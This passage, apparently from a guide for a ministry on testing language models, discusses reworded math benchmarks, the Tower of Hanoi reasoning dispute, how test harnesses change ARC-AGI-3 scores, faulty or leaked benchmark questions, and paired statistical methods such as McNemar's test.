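Someone must also confirm that each problem has a solution. For some puzzles, a formula is enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives one for measuring water with two jugs. The target must be no larger than the bigger jug's capacity and must be divisible by the greatest common divisor of the two capacities. Jugs of 4 and 6 litres therefore cannot measure 5 litres. Most office problems have no such formula, so a person has to solve each one. Impossible problems belong in a separate test, with an answer key that gives credit for saying that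 no solution exists. A ministry would want that reply if fourteen regions' minimum budgets added up to more than the budget ceiling.

### Familiar-looking problems that need another method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains modified versions of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, changing as little of the text as they could. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version needs a new method. A second person checked each answer, and 279 problems remained in each set.

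In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order. The first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third, so the second presenter must be in the middle. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, and each of the 10 sets of neighbours works in two orders, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered the hard version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

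All 18 models did worse on the hard set than on the originals. The table shows six of them, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Originals | Simple | Hard | Drop, originals to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
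| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |

Huang and colleagues put o1-mini's drop at 16.5 points because they measure it from the model's score on the simple set. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

The drops also mix two causes, because the hard problems need a different method and are also more difficult. For example, annotators raised the degree of a polynomial in some problems and made a number too large for anyone to try every case in others. To find out how often models had reused the old method, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems whose easier version the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. If 40% holds for all such failures by o1-mini, which cover at least 20% of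 the problems, memorisation accounts for about 8 points, or half of its drop. But with a sample of only 20 answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, so it is unclear which cause matters more.

Some of these errors have little to do with method. In one original problem, the task is to find all whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The hard version has a new equation, and the task is to find only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found the solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both as its answer. Similarly, an official who asks for the cheapest option might receive a list of every option within budget, but could at least see that error.

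A worked example in the prompt can improve or worsen a model's answers. When Huang and colleagues supplied the original problem with its solution, large proprietary models corrected many of their errors on the hard set but also failed many problems they had previously solved. For most models the net gain was under 5%. Analysts often paste in last year's file as an example for this year's. If a rule has changed since then, the old file may supply useful knowledge along with the wrong method, so a tester should run the variants that need a new method both with and without the file.

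The models had no tools, because a short program that tries every case can solve many of these problems. For the seating problem, a program could list all 720 ordered choices and count the 20 that qualify. A ministry whose model can run code should therefore allow code in the test. Running code won't help a model that misreads the condition, because it will write a correct program for the old problem.

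### Longer solutions by the same method

A problem can also get longer while the method stays the same. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, made 50 templates from GSM8K questions that involve adding several quantities. In one, Billy sells DVDs and his first three customers buy one each. The longer versions add one to six clauses, each about a few more customers who buy a certain number of DVDs each. All ten open models they tested, including those trained specifically for mathematics, became less accurate as the number of clauses grew. A common error was to leave out a term of the sum or count it twice.

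Each added clause makes both the text and the calculation longer, so a tester needs to know which one lowers accuracy. Qu and Gomes tested the effect of text length by padding ordinary school problems with neutral filler until they were as long as versions with an extra calculation. Accuracy changed by only 0.4 points when the model answered directly and 1.6 points when it reasoned first. A sentence or so of extra text is therefore unlikely to explain large drops in accuracy on problems of this size, though much more text might have a different effect.

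More steps mean more chances to go wrong, even for a careful clerk. If each of L steps is right with probability p and the errors are independent, then

accuracy = p^L.

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it will solve about 95% of five-step problems and 61% of fifty-step problems. Some decline with length is therefore normal. A tester can estimate the accuracy per step from short problems, use it to calculate the expected accuracy on long ones, and check whether the model scores lower.

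### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple claimed to have found something worse than a normal decline. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and a program checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

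Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Around that point the models also started to reason less, although they were mostly well below their output limits. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, did not meaningfully improve their results. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

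In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues had no solution. A boat for three people cannot bring six or more pairs across, yet the scoring program counted every such case as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They maintained that their main finding stood because most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

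Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions and ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, so the earlier failures were specific to particular models. It also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That solution takes 197 crossings but is simple, since two pairs can row across and one pair can row back until everyone is over. Gemini found four or five pairs in a boat for three much harder, because very few sequences work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when puzzles differ in structure.

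The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was about output limits. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so the final answer for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, while 13 disks would need about 82,000. Eight disks need only about 2,600, so the limit cannot explain a collapse in accuracy at that size. Lawsen argues instead that models stop before reaching the limit, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first illegal move on eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes as well as cutting answers short.

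Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the same objection by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed increasingly often on puzzles with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The reported accuracy was very high, but there were too few trials for a firm conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the standard program probably appears in training data, so producing it proves little about reasoning. Both points can be true. If an organisation wants 14 regional budgets added up correctly, it should have the model write a formula or program and then check it. The move-by-move test is more informative when the model must follow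 a long procedure for which no program exists.

### Does a sudden fall mean that reasoning has failed?

Small errors alone can cause a sharp fall in accuracy, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If every move has a 99.9% chance of being right, the formula p^L gives a 97% chance of completing the puzzle without an error for five disks, 77% for eight, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. Plotted against the number of disks, accuracy seems to collapse, even though the error rate per move stays the same.

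That simple account does not quite fit the puzzle results. If models typically make their first error around move 40 on the eight-disk puzzle, their error rate is roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate they would solve only about 46% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on those. Its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzle.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't require reasoning to break down. They propose that small errors in a model's attention to earlier text build up together over a long task, and that a wrong token appears once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable quantities, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With q = 2 and a task of length c, it simplifies to

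accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If errors were independent, accuracy of 98% at length 50 would fall only to about 93% at length 200. When errors build up together, a model can therefore do well on short tasks but fail most long ones.

The formula agreed well with most results from about 200,000 prompts, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. It failed completely in one case until Raju and Netrapalli modified the problem. They refit both quantities for each model and prompt, which makes a good fit easier. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes the two Gemini models. The explanation is plausible, but it describes repetitive processing and is little help in predicting whether a model will choose the right method for a new problem.

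Utsho and colleagues report that accuracy still falls abruptly in newer models. In April 2026 they published results from nine puzzles, including Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, for six models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They take this as evidence that the models use brittle rules of thumb, because real reasoning should decline gradually. But the formula p^L, which they use for several of their puzzles, predicts a steep fall even if the model's reasoning doesn't change. Their published scoring procedure also has at least one gap. In a puzzle about jumping checkers, it accepts jumps over either colour, although the rules allow jumps only over the other colour. This would make scores too high, so it cannot explain the falls, but it shows why testers should first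 try a few illegal answers on their scoring program.

When a model's long answers are usually wrong, the remedy depends on the cause. If errors build up over a long task, splitting it into shorter tasks and checking each one may help. If the model picks the wrong method, the checks must include someone asking whether the calculation is the right one for the problem.

### How training data may shape the errors

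Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. This would explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Their explanation is a guess, because they had no access to the training data. Gemini's success with 100 pairs also shows that a rare puzzle can be easy if it follows a simple pattern.

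*MATH-Perturb* offers more direct evidence, since MATH has a public training portion and a separate test portion. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training portion but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On problems from the test portion, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. Nearly all its apparent skill was limited to problems it had probably been trained on. o1-mini showed no such pattern, solving 93.9% of the originals from the training portion and 93.3% of their simple variants.

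To see how training shapes errors, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, which gave them full control of what each model saw. One model learned to sort four numbers and made errors in only 1.7% of ordinary tests. Given 6589 and 6682, such a model may swap the last digits and return 6582 and 6689, neither of which was in the list. In this example, the second digits put 6589 first (5 is less than 6), but the last digits put 6682 first (2 is less than 9). These mixing errors occurred in 6.6% of cases when two digits implied opposite orders, compared with 3.6% when they agreed.

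Zhao and colleagues infer that the models first learn the easiest regularities in the data, which may not match the steps a person would take. In an addition experiment, they replaced the first digit of each answer with a random one. The model then failed to learn the later digits, even though those were still correct. Larger models, and one already trained on ordinary text, also learned addition from the highest digit down, whereas a person would start with the units.

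Most of these models have about 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and each was trained on a single task. The largest commercial models have many thousands of times as many parameters and are trained on a huge range of text. The experiments therefore show that training data can cause such errors, but not whether current models make them or how often. Zhao and colleagues are similarly cautious about their DVD problems, where missing and repeated terms resemble mixing errors but may have another cause.

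Small models are still a useful source of test ideas. A ministry can write some cases in which two cues conflict, such as a region with the highest total cost but the lowest cost per house, and others in which the cues agree. If its model does equally well on both, the finding from small models is no reason for concern on that task.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar problems by giving it small turn-based games without instructions, so it must work out what each action does and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

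In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two setups used different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models. The table gives Astra's score at each reasoning setting.

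| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Effort also mattered far more in the Standard harness, where low effort scored worse than none. An organisation therefore cannot assume that the best setting in one harness is the best in another. The best adapter run scored higher than the best Standard run and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

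OpenAI had described a likely reason in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. The model then had to work out the game again at each turn, from less and less of its history. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in attributing a poor result to something other than its model, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra point to the same explanation.

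Comparisons across harnesses can mislead badly. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the first figure comes from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and acknowledged that TNW had also published the comparison. On the Standard harness alone, the rise is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% in its own software, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The higher figure comes from the vendor, and the two runs may not have used the same games.

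For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. But the baseline describes a typical successful player, since it leaves out people who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the benchmark's measure, even though people can solve every game.

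These results contradict any general claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems, but they do not show how Astra would handle a ministry's file. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize states that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A game also responds to every action, so a player can learn its rules by experimenting, whereas a ministry can't try out several border closures to see what happens.

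A test score measures the model and its harness together. Suppose an analyst has a long conversation with a model about the insulation file and mentions at the start that one region's figures are missing. If the ministry's software deletes the oldest messages in long conversations, the model may later calculate a national total as if the file were complete. A test that asks each question in a new conversation would never reveal this problem. The tester should use the same software as staff will, with the same tools, reasoning effort and output limit, and include some conversations long enough to trigger any deletion or summary. If the ministry later changes one of these settings, the old score no longer describes the system it is using.

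The harness with the higher score may not be the better choice. The Provider Adapter carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, while the Standard harness relies on notes that anyone can read. The notes may not record how the model reached its answer, but they show which facts and rules it carried forward. An auditor could see from them that the calculation no longer included the missing region.

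## Separating a real weakness from leaked questions, faulty tests and chance

Suppose a ministry tests a model on 200 problems. The model solves 176 in their original form and 160 as reworded variants, a drop of 8 percentage points. The new wording may have exposed a real weakness, but the drop could also come from faulty variants, originals that were in the model's training data, or chance. A tester should check those three alternatives in that order, because statistical analysis cannot correct a wrong answer key, and leaked originals would cause a similar drop however often the tester repeated the run.

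### Faulty questions and faulty grading

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its punctuation. If a model answers "1.200 houses", with the full stop that many Europeans use to separate thousands, the program may read 1.2. Faulty questions are also common. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 2,108 school problems, then had others solve them without seeing the intended answers. Only 1,419 passed both this check and an earlier review. Some of the rejected problems were probably sound and the second solver made a mistake, but a ministry's problems are longer and less tidy, so it should expect many disputes too.

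Two audits of coding benchmarks show how much such faults can matter. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software. The model sees the code and a description of the bug, then writes a fix that must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some hidden tests called a function by a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another problem, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three.

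That 59.4% is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining 19.1 points. The share is so high because the engineers looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, and problems that reject correct answers are more likely to be among them. As a model improves on any test, bad questions will tend to make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

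OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best model passed 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken ones. One reason is that some hidden tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix.

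Faults in a test can raise a score as well as lower it, so reviewing only the failures would bias the result in the model's favour. In the ministry's test, reviewers should examine every problem whose outcome changed between the two versions, in either direction, and a sample of the rest. They should not know which version the model solved.

### Signs that questions have leaked

The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also helped reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these needed an "edit_only" parameter, which the description did not explicitly require. The model's chain of thought included a detail from the published release notes, that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1.

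OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Gemini did so after seeing only a task's identification number. A tester can try something similar by giving a model the first half of a published question and asking for the rest. If the model completes it word for word, the question has almost certainly leaked, but it may have leaked even if the model fails.

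Statistical methods look for subtler signs, such as the model assigning an unusually high probability to a question's exact text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten methods by training models on half the questions in each benchmark and checking whether the methods could tell the two halves apart. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, concealed the contamination. Developers of reasoning models use it heavily, so a negative result is weak evidence that a commercial model hasn't been trained on the questions.

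It is usually easier to avoid leaked questions than to detect them.

| Source of questions | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions, written after the model's training | Recall of the question and its answer | They may be harder than the old ones, and later models may train on them |
| A private set | Leaks through publication | Testing sends the questions to the model's provider |
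| Questions generated on demand | Recall of one exact problem | The model may have trained on many problems of the same type |

### Fresh and private questions

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used their checked problems to test whether models had memorised GSM8K. They selected 1,205 problems whose answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K, and called the set GSM1k. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

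Some models, especially those in Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's model families, did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both old and new problems. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so it had not simply memorised answers.

Zhang and colleagues doubted that leaked questions fully explained the drops in score. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but there were exceptions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data and showed hardly any drop. Another model had one of the largest drops but gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar material or released whichever version scored best on the benchmark, and either practice can inflate a score without a leak.

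The ministry can use the same approach to explain its 8-point drop. It needs a third set of problems, newly written in the style of the originals and equally difficult. If the model solves 80% of these, its score on the originals was probably inflated, and 80% is the figure to plan with. If it solves 88%, the rewording is the more likely cause of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and held back a few extra problems in case the set leaked through the companies whose models they tested. They promised to publish it by June 2025, so testers can't assume that newer models haven't trained on it. A ministry's closed files can also serve as a private test set, but the decisions they led to may be public. If newspapers reported that the ministry extended the insulation scheme, a model may recommend extending it because that outcome was in its training data. For such files, testers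 should score the calculations and reasons as well as the recommendation, or change the facts enough to change the right answer.

### Questions generated on demand

A program can create new problems each time someone runs the test. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 tasks, from sorting and averages to Sudoku. The program picks each problem's size and values at random, then a solver finds every correct answer, and the model gets credit for any of them. The program also shrinks problems whose answers would exceed the model's output limit, which avoids one of the disputes over the Tower of Hanoi.

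Srivastava and colleagues calculate that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Even if a model had trained on 10¹² of them, the chance that a new one was among them would be below one in a thousand. But elsewhere they give a minimum of only 10¹² for two of the tasks, and with that number the calculation can't rule out that the model trained on every problem. The count also exaggerates how different the problems are. For example, relabelling the pegs in the Tower of Hanoi creates a new problem with the same sequence of moves.

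This method prevents recall of exact problems, which is all that Srivastava and colleagues claim for it. They regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as a real ability. In a conference presentation of *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) measured how much such practice helps. They trained five models on 66,000 generated problems and tested them on different ones. Scores rose by 27% to 38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10% to 15% on the hard ones. A high score may therefore come from practice on the same type of problem, so it is useful to a ministry mainly if its files are of that type.

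The presentation also contrasts scores above 90% on GSM8K with scores of around 50% on generated tasks, and concludes that fixed benchmarks greatly overestimate ability. That contrast mixes the effect of using fixed questions with the effect of difficulty, because BeyondBench includes Sudoku and other puzzles that are harder than school arithmetic. Scores also depend on access to tools. GPT-5 scored 83.6% with them and 66.8% without.

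A ministry could generate fresh insulation problems from a template in the same way, but they would all need the same subtraction and division.

A language model can also rewrite published questions. In *ThinkBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) moved problems into new settings and added typing errors or irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9% relative to the originals on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and by 11.8% on the 2024 problems. The researchers took the larger fall on older problems as evidence that these had leaked.

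ThinkBench's scoring causes some of the drop in scores. Each problem had three versions with added errors or text. The models answered each version once, configured so that their answers could vary, and only the worst result counted. Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time however it is worded. If attempts are independent, it solves all three versions only about 51% of the time (0.8³). ThinkBench averages that with the score for the new setting, also 80% here, which gives about 66%. That is 18% lower than 80%, even though rewording doesn't affect the model.

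Chance could affect both sets of problems, so it does not automatically explain the difference between them. But the 2024 set has only 30 problems, and DeepSeek-R1's fall of 6.3% on it amounts to one and a half problems. People checked the rewritten 2024 problems but not the 500 rewritten older ones, so faulty rewrites might explain part of the larger fall on the older set. A simpler comparison in the same work is more convincing. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 74% of the older problems and 50% of the 2024 ones, while the median human score was about the same in both periods.

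### Random variation

Once the tester has removed faulty and leaked problems, chance can still affect the result in two ways. The model may answer the same question differently on another run, and a different but equally suitable set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder for it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. For a score on a randomly chosen question,

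total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs on the same question.

Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, so the tester needs more questions to reduce it further.

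Many testers instead set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the ministry will also use the model at zero. The model may then always correctly answer a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 40% of the time. In his example, this triples the variance between questions, so a single run is no more precise than before and repeating it no longer helps.

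### A paired comparison

The ministry has run each problem in both forms, so besides comparing 176 with 160, it can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

| | Variant solved | Variant failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 152 | 24 | 176 |
| Original failed | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The model lost 24 problems and gained 8, so the drop is (24 − 8)/200 = 8 points. Write b for the losses, c for the gains and n for the number of pairs. The standard error, which measures how much the drop would typically vary from one set of problems to another, is

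SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(32 − 1.28) / 200 ≈ 0.0277, or 2.77 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 2.6 to 13.4 points. If many testers repeated the exercise with new problems, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true drop. Treating the originals and variants as two unrelated sets would give a wider interval, from 0.9 to 15.1 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a hard problem tends to be hard in both forms, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared difficulty.

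Using pairing and repeated runs together makes it possible to detect smaller differences between models. Wang estimates how far apart two models must be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before the difference is unlikely to be chance. Without pairing, the gap must be about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4 for typical pairs of models.

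McNemar's test asks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. If rewording made no difference, each of the 32 changed outcomes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The 168 unchanged outcomes say nothing about the direction, so the test ignores them. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual formula,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 32 = 8.

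Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance. An exact calculation, which treats the changes as 32 coin tosses, gives a 0.7% chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 in either direction. The same drop is weaker evidence when more answers change in both directions. If the model had lost 40 problems and gained 24, the drop would still be 8 points, but the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 6%.

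The exact calculation is safer when few outcomes change. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example of 20 problems in which a new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. The formula gives a probability of about 2%, while the exact calculation gives 4%. A tester who cares only about deterioration can count only splits in that direction, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) does to check whether a compressed model has become less accurate. That halves the probability, so the tester must choose this version before seeing the results.

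Neither version can correct for faulty variants. If reviewers find that 6 of the 24 lost problems had wrong answer keys, and find no faults elsewhere, removing those pairs leaves 18 losses and 8 gains out of 194. The drop shrinks to 5.2 points and the exact probability rises from 0.7% to 7.6%, which makes a clear result doubtful.

### Why variants of one template are not independent

The calculation so far assumes 200 independent problems. Suppose instead that a tester made them from 40 templates, filling each with five sets of numbers, and wrote one rewording per template. A rewording that hides the running costs in a footnote does so in all five problems made from that template. The model may then fail all five for that one reason, so those failures provide much less evidence than five independent ones would.

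If each template has m problems, and ρ is the correlation between changes in outcome within a template, the variance of the drop grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With five problems per template and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the standard error becomes √3 times as large, or 4.8 points. The interval then runs from −1.4 to 17.4 points, which includes zero. In this example, any correlation above about 0.3 would make the interval include zero.

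Published tests have the same problem. Miller looked at MGSM, which contains 250 school problems in ten languages, and found that allowing for the connection between translations almost doubled the standard error. The same kind of adjustment tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical language model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

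The ministry can calculate an approximate interval for the drop without estimating the correlation. A program draws 40 templates at random from the ministry's 40, allowing repeats, and calculates the drop using all the problems in each template drawn. Repeating this several thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends drawing whole questions with all their paraphrases to account for the same kind of correlation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes paired and clustered calculations. Writing more templates is a better use of time than writing a sixth version of each existing one.

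### How much of the variation comes from wording

With several wordings of each problem, a tester can estimate how much of the variation in results comes from the wording and how much from the problems themselves. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, record each result Y as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and split the variance:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance of the problems' average scores. V_prompt is the variance in scores across wordings of the same problem, averaged over all problems. Suppose a model tries four problems in four wordings each and solves 10 of the 16 versions, an accuracy of 0.625.

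| Problem | Wordings solved | Average score | Squared distance from 0.625 | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.141 | 0 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.141 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.391 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.172 | 0.0625 |

The total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234, which equals 0.172 + 0.0625 after rounding. Wording accounts for 0.0625/0.234, or 27%, of the variance, all of it from problem C. Problem D adds nothing to this share because the model fails it every time, but it may be the most serious weakness of the four.

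The share of variance that lies between wordings of the same problem can also be large when a model loses little accuracy. If a model solves 99% of all versions and its few failures are scattered across different problems, nearly all of its variance lies between wordings. A test report should therefore give the accuracy next to the share.

Even the 27% may be partly chance. If each wording of problem C was run only once, it's possible that the model solves that problem half the time whatever the wording. Ten runs per wording would show whether the wording matters. It does if the model succeeds every time on two wordings and fails every time on the other two, but it probably doesn't if the model succeeds about five times out of ten on all four. Romanou and colleagues used single runs, so they describe their wording share as an upper bound.

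They tested eight main models on eight public benchmarks, six of them multiple choice. They altered the questions by damaging words with typing errors, extra spaces or deletions; adding blank lines or quotation marks around the text; adding material such as a persona; and paraphrasing. Reviewers and a language model checked samples of the altered questions and judged that 99.8% kept all the information needed.

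On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.6 points and GPT-5 lost 5.1. These averages use the worst alteration of each kind, so a typical alteration lowers scores less. Damaged words lowered scores the most, by 6.5 points for Opus and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Opus's by only 0.4, though GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions in ways that make them easier for models.

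GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more, but reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Opus reasoned before answering, its average drop on three kinds of damaged text shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Smaller models lost more. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points when blank lines or quotation marks surrounded the prompt, and an average of 11.5 points across the four kinds of alteration. These two figures may explain why Romanou and colleagues give the largest drop as about 21% in their abstract and 12% in their conclusion.

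Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Part of that is probably chance, since two models with nearly equal scores can swap places on a rerun. Still, if an organisation picks a model because it leads a ranking by one point, that lead may depend on details such as punctuation. The organisation should compare the leading candidates on its own documents, with the typing errors left in.

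### Confirming a real weakness

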